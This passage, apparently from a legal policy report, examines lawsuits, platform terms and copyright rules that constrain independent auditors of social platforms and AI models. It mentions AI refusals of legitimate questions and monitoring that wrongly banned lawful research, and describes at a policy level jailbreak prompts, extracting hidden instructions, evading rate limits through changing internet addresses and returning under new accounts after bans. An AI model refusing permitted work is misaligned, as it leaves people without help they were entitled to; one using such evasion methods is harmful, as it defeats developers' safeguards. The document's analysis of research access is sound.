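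Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole of *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.* on March 25, 2024. He found that X had no losses it could recover from CCDH under contract law, so he did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms.

CCDH accepted the terms when it opened its account in 2019, before Musk owned the company. At that time, the company had policies meant to limit the reach of harmful posts. Judge Breyer thought it implausible that CCDH could have foreseen that banned accounts would return, that it would publish a report about them, and that advertisers would withdraw tens of millions of dollars in spending. X's lawyers replied that the terms warned users that policies might change. Breyer answered that this reasoning would make any change foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement meaningless.

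Breyer's constitutional reasoning is more useful to other auditors, since it doesn't depend on when they signed up. X conceded at the hearing that it had alleged no damages from the scraping alone. Its losses came from what CCDH published. To be compensated for that kind of harm, a company has to meet the First Amendment's strict requirements for defamation, which for a public figure include proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. X had not sued for defamation. Breyer compared X to Food Lion, a grocery chain that ABC had investigated undercover. An appeals court had refused to let the chain recover lost sales by suing over how the reporters got their footage.

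Auditors are still liable for costs that their methods cause directly. Breyer contrasted X's claim with a case in which anti-abortion activists had secretly filmed Planned Parenthood's staff. Planned Parenthood could recover what it spent on security because it would probably have spent that money even if the activists had never released the videos. X tried to add similar costs to its claim, saying that its engineers and security staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, investigating, and that new defenses against scraping had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Breyer refused to allow the amendment. CCDH's openness about its methods helped it here, though such openness can look like an admission of wrongdoing. Its report had named the tool and the number of tweets, so there was little to investigate, and the collection was too small to have plausibly strained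 the platform.

The hacking claim also failed for lack of loss. CCDH had reached Brandwatch's servers rather than X's, and X did not allege that anyone had corrupted or deleted data. Breyer did not say whether using another subscriber's login counts as access without authorization, so the practice remains risky.

CCDH also benefited from being sued in California, where an "anti-SLAPP" law lets defendants ask a court to strike weak claims early if those claims arise from speech on a public issue. Breyer treated CCDH's data collection as newsgathering, which the law protects. But the law does not apply to federal claims, such as those under the CFAA, and some states have no comparable law.

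X appealed, and the ACLU, the ACLU of Northern California, EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to go further than Breyer had (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2024). California courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and the groups argued that a ban on scraping should fail this test when a company uses it against public-interest research. Such a ruling would help researchers more than the ruling on damages, because they would no longer be in breach.

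Companies may also find the damages ruling easier to work around. Terms that X introduced in November 2024 set damages in advance at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. CCDH's sample was far below that threshold, but a very large study could exceed it, and the researchers would then struggle to argue that X's loss was unforeseeable.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared skeptical of X's case. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings, and the court does not appear to have issued a decision by early December.

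### When copyright law overrides the contract

Bright Data was a less sympathetic defendant than CCDH. It scraped X on a commercial scale and sold both the data and the tools for scraping it. It still won in the same court, six weeks after CCDH did, on grounds that could help researchers more widely.

Alsup separated X's claims about the use of its computers from its claims about the copying of its data. The claims about computer use failed because X had not shown that the scraping harmed its servers. He noted that a scraper may even burden a server less than a browser does, since it can request just the part of a page it needs. He let X ask for another chance to plead such harm.

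The second complaint failed because federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Alsup found that X's contract terms conflicted with the Copyright Act. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive license to display and distribute them. That license doesn't allow X to stop other people from copying the posts, which X was trying to do through its terms of service.

Judge Alsup found that this would have upset the balance of copyright law in several ways. X would control material that belongs to its users. It would also abolish fair use, the rule that people may sometimes copy a protected work without permission, for example to criticize it. And it would restrict the use of usernames, like counts and other facts that copyright leaves free for anyone to use. Alsup thought X wanted it "both ways", controlling its users' material while keeping the legal protections that platforms enjoy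 when they merely carry other people's content. X could have asked its users for ownership or an exclusive license, but it might then have lost those protections.

A researcher who copies posts to study or criticize a platform would seem to have a better claim to fair use than a company that sells them in bulk. But the ruling covers public posts, and X did not allege that Bright Data had logged in to collect them. The ruling would do little for someone who opens tester accounts, because the breach there is giving false details, which has nothing to do with copyright. Alsup acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the question, and other trial judges need not follow him. He also made clear that X could still use technical measures to keep scrapers out.

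He made one exception, saying that copyright law should not override a platform's claim if it is trying to protect its users' privacy. X could not rely on this exception because it was willing to let people copy its users' posts if they paid. Facebook had made privacy its main argument three years earlier, in a dispute with researchers at New York University (NYU).

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

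Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at NYU, helped create Ad Observer, the browser extension behind the Ad Observatory. Volunteers shared limited, anonymous information through it. The researchers published the results on a website, where reporters in several states looked up political advertising in their area.

In October 2020, with the presidential election two weeks away, Edelson and McCoy received a cease-and-desist letter from Facebook. The company told them to stop using the extension and take down their published results. They kept going. More than nine months later, in early August 2021, Facebook disabled both their accounts and that of a lead engineer on the project. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), whose lawyers represented the two researchers, said this happened hours after Edelson told Facebook that she and McCoy were studying disinformation on the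 platform around the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

Facebook said it was protecting people who had never agreed to take part. It said the extension collected data about users who had not installed it and might have revealed who had liked or commented on an ad. It also said it had acted in line with the privacy program required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

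Facebook had reason to be nervous about academics collecting data. In the mid-2010s, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand Facebook users installed. Those users had consented to some data collection, but Facebook's interface at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, who had not. Kogan passed information on as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charges over its handling of privacy, and accepted a new order requiring much closer supervision of outside developers.

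Facebook had some reason to be cautious. Kogan too had an academic post and a research purpose. A browser extension runs while its user is logged in, so a badly written or dishonest one could read private messages and friends' posts along with the ads. A user's consent cannot cover what other people have written on her page. If Facebook allowed every extension whose developers promised to use it responsibly, it would have to check their code and each update to it, and it would take much of the blame for any leak.

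Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Mark Warner noted in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2021) that both the NYU team and independent researchers had confirmed that the team's extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad and could not pick up personal posts. The senators asked whether the "users" who had not consented were really advertisers. An advertiser that pays to show strangers a political message has a weak claim to privacy in that message. The comparison with Kogan is also inexact, since Facebook's own interface gave him friends' personal details.

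Facebook pointed to research data it offered academics through an official program. According to reports the senators cited, the program covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. The 100-person minimum would exclude some of the most narrowly targeted ads, which are the hardest for outsiders to find by other means.

The FTC rejected Facebook's reliance on its order within days. On August 5, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021) that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that Facebook had promised the week before to keep his staff informed of important developments, and had then invoked the order in public without warning them. By then, Facebook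 had acknowledged that the order did not require it to act.

Facebook's general worry about extensions was reasonable, but it was a weak ground for banning this one, because outsiders had been able to check what it did. The timing is also suspicious, though it does not prove a motive. Still, the FTC's letter did not help the researchers get their accounts back. Levine wrote that it was not the agency's role to settle disputes between Facebook and third parties. Facebook was allowed to make an exception but did not have to.

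### Challenging a ban

Banned users have little chance of getting their accounts back through the courts. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had broken their agreement by canceling its account. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the court held Meta had acted as a publisher and was therefore protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields websites from many lawsuits over content that other people provide. A researcher who thinks a platform broke its side of the contract may therefore never get a hearing on that claim, even though the platform can sue researchers for breaking its terms.

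Returning under another name after a ban increases the legal risk. In *Bright Data*, Alsup described a hypothetical company that a platform bans for harmful activity, with an explanation and a warning never to return, and that then resumes the same activity through a different account. He suggested that this could support a fraud claim. The invented housing researcher's second account resembles this example, although asking a few thousand questions about rent is far from the harmful activity he described. The company could easily show that she had broken its terms, but it would have more difficulty showing damage, because on Breyer's reasoning she would owe nothing for customers who left after reading her study.

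Researchers have also tried to get a ruling before they take the risk. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a browser extension that would let Facebook users unfollow all their friends, groups and pages at once, and to study how an empty feed changed their experience. Facebook had threatened the developer of an earlier version and banned him from the site. In May 2024 Zuckerman sued Meta, relying on another part of Section 230, which protects people who make tools to filter out unwanted content. A federal judge in California dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* that November as premature because he had not yet built the tool, and she did not rule on his legal theory. A researcher in his position may therefore have to finish the software, and perhaps release it, before a court will decide whether releasing it is legal.

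### How much research the threats prevent

Studies that never happen are rarely recorded, so evidence of a chilling effect is limited. The best-known figure, more than 100 disrupted studies of X, comes from the survey mentioned earlier. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access to platforms, ran the survey, and Reuters reported it in November 2023. Breyer quoted the figure in a footnote to his ruling.

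The number refers to studies, not people, and one researcher may have given up several. People whose projects had collapsed also had more reason to respond, so the results can't show what share of all research on X suffered. The results can't isolate the effect of legal threats either. Fear of being sued was common, but the survey came out only months after X had sued CCDH and started charging high prices for data. Researchers who could no longer afford the data would have stopped even without a legal threat.

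The lawsuits give researchers good reason to worry about the cost of a defense. CCDH won at the first opportunity but was still in court two and a half years later. In November 2023, after Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", X sued Media Matters, another non-profit, in Texas over a report that ads from major brands were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. X also sued Media Matters for defamation in Ireland. A California judge ordered X to halt the Irish case, but *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to seek to move the dispute to California. X can therefore continue the case in Ireland, where American speech protections are of limited use to Media Matters.

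Edelson and McCoy carried on for months after Facebook's letter, which shows that threats do not always stop research. But they had the backing of the Knight First Amendment Institute and a commercial law firm. A doctoral student without such support might well choose another topic.

### The loss of official data tools

Researchers can avoid most of these risks by using the interfaces that platforms provide, if they can get access. From January 2021, Twitter (now X) let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk took over, the company announced that it would end free access. Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets and $5,000 bought a million. Packages for larger users reportedly started at $42,000 a month, or about half a million dollars a year, which is more than many research grants. Because X's terms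 also forbid scraping, a researcher who can't afford these prices has to work with a small sample or break the contract.

Facebook's most useful tool for outsiders was CrowdTangle, which it bought in 2016 and offered free to newsrooms and researchers. It showed which public posts were spreading fastest on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists often used it for stories that embarrassed the company. Meta shut it down on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many people have viewed a post. But only researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions can apply for access, so most newsrooms can't use it. European law now gives some researchers a right to data from large platforms, but in the United States a company can still withdraw a tool like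 this whenever it chooses.

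## What AI companies' rules forbid and how researchers lose their accounts

AI developers sell access to almost anyone who will pay, so auditors can begin work without a special data tool. But to open an account, they must accept conditions, mostly in the usage policy, that forbid much of what they want to do. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or, in principle, sue for breach of contract.

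### How rules against misuse catch researchers

AI companies write usage policies to stop people from using a model to build malware, harass someone or plan an attack. The policies usually also forbid jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that the model ignores its restrictions. Safety researchers jailbreak models to learn how easily a criminal could get dangerous answers. Their prompts may be identical to a criminal's, because they have to make dangerous requests to learn whether a model refuses them.

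Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited many of the methods used in published jailbreak research. The companies' documentation often encouraged outside research without explaining when testing was allowed. Cohere, by contrast, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks, provided that testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

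### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven companies, taking one main system from each: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection's chatbot, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney's image generator and Cohere's Command. They checked whether each company offered a public API, access to more than the system's finished outputs, a program for researchers, a bug bounty (a reward for reporting security flaws), and a safe harbor for good-faith research. They also checked whether the company explained how it caught and punished violations, gave users reasons for its decisions, and let them appeal.

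OpenAI did best, earning at least partial credit for everything except giving reasons. Midjourney earned credit only for its appeals process. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement in any detail. No company told users which prompt had broken which rule, though Google and Inflection gave general explanations. The researchers found no appeals process at Google, Anthropic, Meta or Cohere.

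These scores describe what the companies had published, which can differ from how they treated people. Midjourney got its credit for appeals even though Longpre and colleagues knew of more researcher suspensions there than at any other company surveyed. They also knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many people lost accounts or what they had been doing.

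The evidence about chilling effects is weaker than the policy comparison because it comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. Many said they were worried about suspension, so they waited until someone else had tried a kind of test and then copied it closely. Some had an incentive to study milder attacks, or to test text rather than disturbing images, because these seemed less likely to provoke the company. Participants also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programs.

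Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether, so it may understate the problem. But they were arguing for new protections, and they don't say how many people reported each experience. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, which fits the large number of jailbreak papers published by then. Researchers could usually break the rules without losing their accounts, but they could not know in advance when a company would enforce them.

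### An artist's tests of Midjourney

The paper describes one case in detail. Reid Southen, an artist, tested whether Midjourney would reproduce existing images, and in January 2024 he and the scientist Gary Marcus published an article arguing that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It did not refund suspended users, so the cost could soon reach hundreds of dollars, and it blocked their email addresses and credit cards, which made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is one of the paper's many authors, so this is partly his own version of the dispute.

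Midjourney warned customers in its terms at the time that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause did not mention research. But an artist who asks for a famous film character to see whether the model has copied it is trying to produce an image that might infringe, and could reasonably think the warning applied. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access to the model if its outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

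OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of having "hacked" ChatGPT, also over prompts meant to reveal copying. In 2025 the judge in the newspaper's lawsuit let the main copyright claims proceed without deciding whether the prompts amounted to hacking, so other companies cannot rely on the accusation as precedent.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules in late 2026

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development and real-money gambling. The ban on unsolicited testing was already in the *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect in October 2025.

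Read literally, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing allows only its staff and the evaluators it invites to do such testing. It excludes independent auditors because the company did not choose them. But OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, and it may have meant something narrower, such as using its models to probe other organizations' systems without their permission.

The policy also allows customers to use the models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking". This permission appears in a passage about training rival models and applies only "within these boundaries", so it is probably not a general exemption for auditors. Measuring how well a model does algebra is clearly allowed, but measuring how often it gives dangerous medical advice is both model evaluation and safety testing, and the policy doesn't settle which rule applies.

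Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is easier to interpret. Users may not jailbreak the model or bypass its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". An auditor can therefore ask for permission, but she has to tell the company about the test, and the company can refuse. The policy doesn't forbid asking ordinary questions to look for bias, and Anthropic asks users to report outputs they think are biased or harmful.

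OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' answers to train substitutes for those models, because a copy could acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban extends to answers collected during an evaluation if they are "later used or supplied" for such training. Auditors who publish their prompts and answers so that others can check the results cannot stop a rival developer from training on the data, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would hold the auditors responsible. Google's terms for Gemini also forbid using the service to develop competing models.

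Anthropic's restriction is broader because it forbids using outputs to train any AI model without authorization. An auditor with thousands of answers to sort might train a small classifier to label them. That would seem to break the rule, even though the classifier would not compete with Claude.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) requires consumers who use ChatGPT to register with accurate information, which rules out tester accounts with invented details. It also bans automatic extraction of outputs, which rules out scripts. Auditors can use programs to send prompts through OpenAI's API, which is covered by a separate business contract, but then they aren't testing quite the same product that ordinary ChatGPT users see.

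### Programs for approved researchers

OpenAI can make exceptions to its usage policies for particular partners, but these may require written terms and cover only the approved partner and use. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers researchers generally up to $1,000 in API credits for work with its publicly available models. The company says it especially wants to support researchers with little money or institutional backing.

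The suggested topics include how people could misuse the API and what kinds of red teaming would help developers. Yet participants must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI tells safety researchers who lose their accounts by mistake to appeal. An approved project may no longer count as "unsolicited", but OpenAI doesn't promise that on the application page. OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to deliver the credits, by which time it may have changed the model the researcher wanted to study.

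Researchers in a few sensitive fields can apply for looser safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI began offering a more permissive model to vetted security companies and researchers, after some partners complained that earlier models had refused legitimate questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

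These programs mainly help people who use AI to study something else, such as a virus or a company's network. They can also be hard to join. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* accepts only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, customers must name someone responsible for monitoring insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A journalist working alone could not meet these requirements, though a university laboratory might.

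Bug bounties are open to more people but cover a limited range of flaws. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, although the company gives an address for reporting them. Anthropic has run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. The first began by invitation only, according to Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*. A later one paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system Anthropic had not yet released, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

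OpenAI also has a bounty for safety problems that conventional security programs leave out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a flaw qualifies only if an attacker could use it to cause material harm and OpenAI could fix it through clear steps. Biased housing advice would probably fail both tests, since it involves no attacker and may have no simple fix.

The two companies' published rules and programs allow a comparison with 2024 on six of the eight points in the survey.

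| What the survey looked for | OpenAI, early 2024 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, early 2024 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researcher program | Yes | Credits, plus vetted access in cybersecurity and biology | Limited early access | Vetted access in cybersecurity and life sciences |
| Bug bounty | Yes | Yes, with another for safety flaws | No | Yes, including for jailbreaks of its filters |
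| Explanation of how it enforces its rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific reasons for a penalty | No | Not promised in its terms | No | Not promised in its usage policy |
| Appeals | Yes | Yes | None found | Not mentioned in its usage policy |

Most of the additions since 2024 are for people whom the company has approved or who report the flaws it wants to hear about, so an auditor with an ordinary account has gained little. Anthropic's usage policy has no appeals clause. The company may still reconsider a ban, but a suspended researcher would have to look elsewhere to learn how to ask.

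### Eleven days without an account

In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as @log4j. The researcher had been using its models to help analyze the software in their own Samsung television, and had described the work publicly two days before the ban. OpenAI gave the reason in its notice as "Cyber Abuse". The researcher lost access to about $500 in credit, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

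The ban drew wide criticism online. Three days after the researcher announced it, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company had never banned using its coding tool for reverse engineering. On November 3, OpenAI restored the researcher's access and apologized by email, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. It did not explain in the email what had triggered the ban.

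This case shows that OpenAI's monitoring can wrongly flag lawful research as an attack, and that the company will sometimes reverse a decision. It was not retaliation against a critic, because the researcher was studying a television, not auditing OpenAI. @log4j was already well known and the complaint attracted a great deal of attention, so a student with few followers might wait longer. Even an 11-day wait could ruin a study that compares a model's answers before and after an election, because researchers can't collect the missing answers later.

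### Why a ban can deter more than a lawsuit

A lawsuit would hurt a researcher far more than a suspension but is much less likely. X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate failed because X had no losses it could recover. An AI company can close an account in moments without showing that the user broke a rule or caused a loss.

The contracts give companies wide discretion to restrict accounts. OpenAI's consumer terms allow suspension if it determines that someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI" or others. The terms do not limit harm to physical or technical damage, so OpenAI could try to apply this clause to research that embarrasses it. Anthropic's policy lets it warn, slow, limit or remove users whom it only suspects of breaking the rules.

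A researcher who wants to challenge a suspension has few options beyond an appeal to the company that imposed it. American consumers who use ChatGPT agree to settle disputes other than small claims through private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. OpenAI also limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Few lawyers would take a case worth so little. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use of its service.

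The threat of a ban matters less to researchers who can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some cybersecurity researchers have left restrictive American models for open alternatives, some of them Chinese. Switching is reasonable for someone who needs an assistant, but not for someone auditing ChatGPT or Claude.

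### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Companies have a serious reason for enforcing these rules against people who say they are researchers. A request for working malicious code looks the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from someone planning to attack the hospital. If companies exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim it too. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests that even a genuine research job doesn't guarantee that a request is harmless.

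OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that automated monitoring for suspicious activity may disrupt legitimate work by developers and security professionals while the company adjusts it. This is partly why OpenAI offers separate access to people whose identity it has checked. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that the company uses both automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its policy. A human reviewer may notice that thousands of odd prompts form an experiment, but the companies have too many users for people to read everything.

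The argument is strongest for biology and cybersecurity, where a single useful answer could help someone cause great harm. It is much weaker for an artist checking whether a model copies film stills, because mistakenly allowing that test only produces another unwanted picture. Companies can also look beyond the prompts to a researcher's university address, published plan or earlier work, and Longpre and colleagues propose ways for outside institutions to help with this. The difficulty of spotting researchers also doesn't explain why a company would refuse to give reasons after suspending one. The company might fear that detailed reasons would teach attackers how to avoid detection, but it could still name the rule it applied and have a person review the appeal.

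### The housing researcher's account

Suppose OpenAI's rules applied to the chatbot in the hypothetical case. The researcher's matched questions about where to rent are ordinary, and she could describe them as model evaluation. Her script is a clearer violation because she ran it from a consumer account. If she had used the API, she would have avoided the ban on automatic extraction, but she would then have had to show that the API's answers resembled the chatbot's.

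Her requests for a discriminatory ad and for ethnic insults would be harder to defend. She made them on her own initiative to see whether the safeguards would fail, and under Anthropic's rules she would have needed advance permission to try to bypass them. The policy also forbids promoting discrimination, though that was not her aim.

Using one account for both kinds of prompts was a practical mistake. The forbidden ones were a small part of her study, but they put all of it at risk. She could have finished the questions about rent and saved the answers before sending anything more provocative. She could also have applied for permission to run the second part, but she would have had to wait a long time and would have alerted the company to what she was looking for.

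Anthropic's policy forbids returning through a different account after a ban, so her second account would have been a new violation even if the first suspension was a mistake. It also forbids other customers from giving a banned person access. A colleague who wanted to check her results could repeat the rental questions from his own account, but he could not lend her his login.

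## Whether copyright law forbids testing an AI model

An AI company that closes an auditor's account might also accuse her of illegally bypassing its technical protections. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to fight digital piracy, makes it unlawful to "circumvent" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright protects software, and AI developers protect theirs with passwords, usage limits and filters. In 2023 and 2024, researchers asked the US government for permission to bypass these measures to test AI models.

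### What counts as breaking a lock

Under the statute, a measure controls access to a work if its ordinary operation requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. An encrypted film disc is the standard example, because a player needs the right key to show the film. Circumventing a measure means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's permission.

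Breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work can be illegal even if the person then does nothing wrong with the work. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that bypasses a software lock to repair an MRI machine it owns.

Unlike the CFAA, Section 1201 doesn't require a company to prove a $5,000 loss. A successful plaintiff can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who circumvent access controls willfully and for financial gain, which would exclude most academics.

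Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into Section 1201 and created a process for adding temporary ones. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. People who want an exemption have to show that Section 1201 is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within the next three years.

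One temporary exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, provided the researcher works on a lawfully acquired device or has permission from the computer's owner or operator. It can cover someone who looks for flaws in a router they bought, but not someone who tests a chatbot on the developer's servers without permission. Like the Justice Department's policy on the CFAA, the exemption may not cover a test for racial bias.

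Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools for breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress cannot make exceptions to that ban, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to prohibition on circumvention of copyright protection systems for access control* (2021). Auditors who publish their methods therefore have another reason to care whether those methods count as circumvention.

### The petition for AI research

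In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. He didn't propose wording for the rule or take part in the public hearings, so others made most of the arguments for it.

His supporters included HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. A group of academics, several of whom co-wrote the safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues, also filed comments. They wanted the exemption to cover research on AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and sexual imagery. They said that developers' account rules, usage limits and filters obstructed this work, and that fear of liability under Section 1201 made the problem worse.

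The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of research that tests AI models. The Hacking Policy Council later described these letters as calls for specific legal protections.

No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. The organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the exemption would cover any disc player with an AI feature. ACT, a trade association for app makers, thought the exemption had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, objected that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break. Both the coalition and the disc licensors argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

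### Why the Register refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, largely because she agreed with that last argument. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains her reasons. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

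Perlmutter considered only generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers and offer online, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because the supporters' evidence concerned those. She called the research valuable and thought it probably made lawful use of any copyrighted material. But the supporters had to show that Section 1201 was hindering the research, and she found that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which would let them ban a researcher even if an exemption were granted.

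She also found little evidence that anyone had abandoned a study because of Section 1201. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests of jailbreak prompts because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The team didn't say that fear of a lawsuit had influenced its decision. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, but he opened two more accounts and finished his project. There was no sign that the company had threatened him under Section 1201.

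Perlmutter accepted that the supporters didn't necessarily need to produce threatening letters, but they offered no example of a study dropped because of Section 1201. The paper by Longpre and colleagues even weakened the supporters' case on causation. Perlmutter quoted its statement that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

She then examined three practices that the supporters had called circumvention and found that none was likely to break a lock covered by the statute.

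A login system is a classic access control, and hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's, then logging in with a valid password. Most trial courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, isn't circumvention. Perlmutter agreed but added that she was not approving the practice.

**Getting around rate limits.** A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. It doesn't require a key or any other information from the user, so Perlmutter thought it was not an access control under the statute. One way to avoid hitting the limit is to make a script wait longer after each error message, as OpenAI teaches customers to do in its documentation. Perlmutter regarded this as closer to obeying the limit than evading it. Another way is to send requests from changing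 internet addresses. She was more tentative about that because the supporters had said little about it, but she cited a ruling that a website's blocks on certain internet providers were not effective controls when scrapers could still reach the site through others.

Guardrails include filters, the developer's hidden instructions, and training that teaches the model to refuse. Perlmutter reasoned that none of these requires a key, since an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts will get through. She also reasoned that a jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt and doesn't disable anything. She noted that guardrails are unreliable even when nobody attacks them. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content without any special effort by the testers.

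Perlmutter reached a similar view of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. The academics had cited research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. But the same research found that this can happen accidentally when customers fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, which suggests that refusal training is a weak barrier.

### The disagreement over hidden instructions

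NTIA wanted the exemption granted. It agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreak prompts. NTIA argued that a researcher circumvents an access control when she uses a jailbreak prompt to extract hidden instructions that a model has been trained not to reveal.

Perlmutter answered that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to qualify. As under the CFAA, the case for liability is weaker when a prompt makes the model write something new than when one extracts hidden instructions. A developer might claim copyright in those instructions, so NTIA has the better argument about extraction.

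As a fallback, NTIA proposed reading the existing security exemption to cover some trustworthiness research. It suggested that a model's discriminatory answers might in themselves be a "security flaw." Perlmutter declined the proposal. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and it would still exclude most of the researchers concerned because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

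NTIA would have left that requirement out of a new AI exemption, but Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about letting people bypass access controls on servers they have no legal right to use. Because large models cost money to run, she worried that heavy unauthorized use could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

### Why supporters called it a partial win

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, giving the Hacking Policy Council's reaction for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, wrote that AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate" because the Copyright Office had confirmed that three common techniques don't, by themselves, violate Section 1201. A researcher who is threatened over one of these techniques can now quote the Register in reply. Granting the exemption might even have hurt some researchers because, as Perlmutter warned, it could have implied that similar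 work outside the exemption was illegal.

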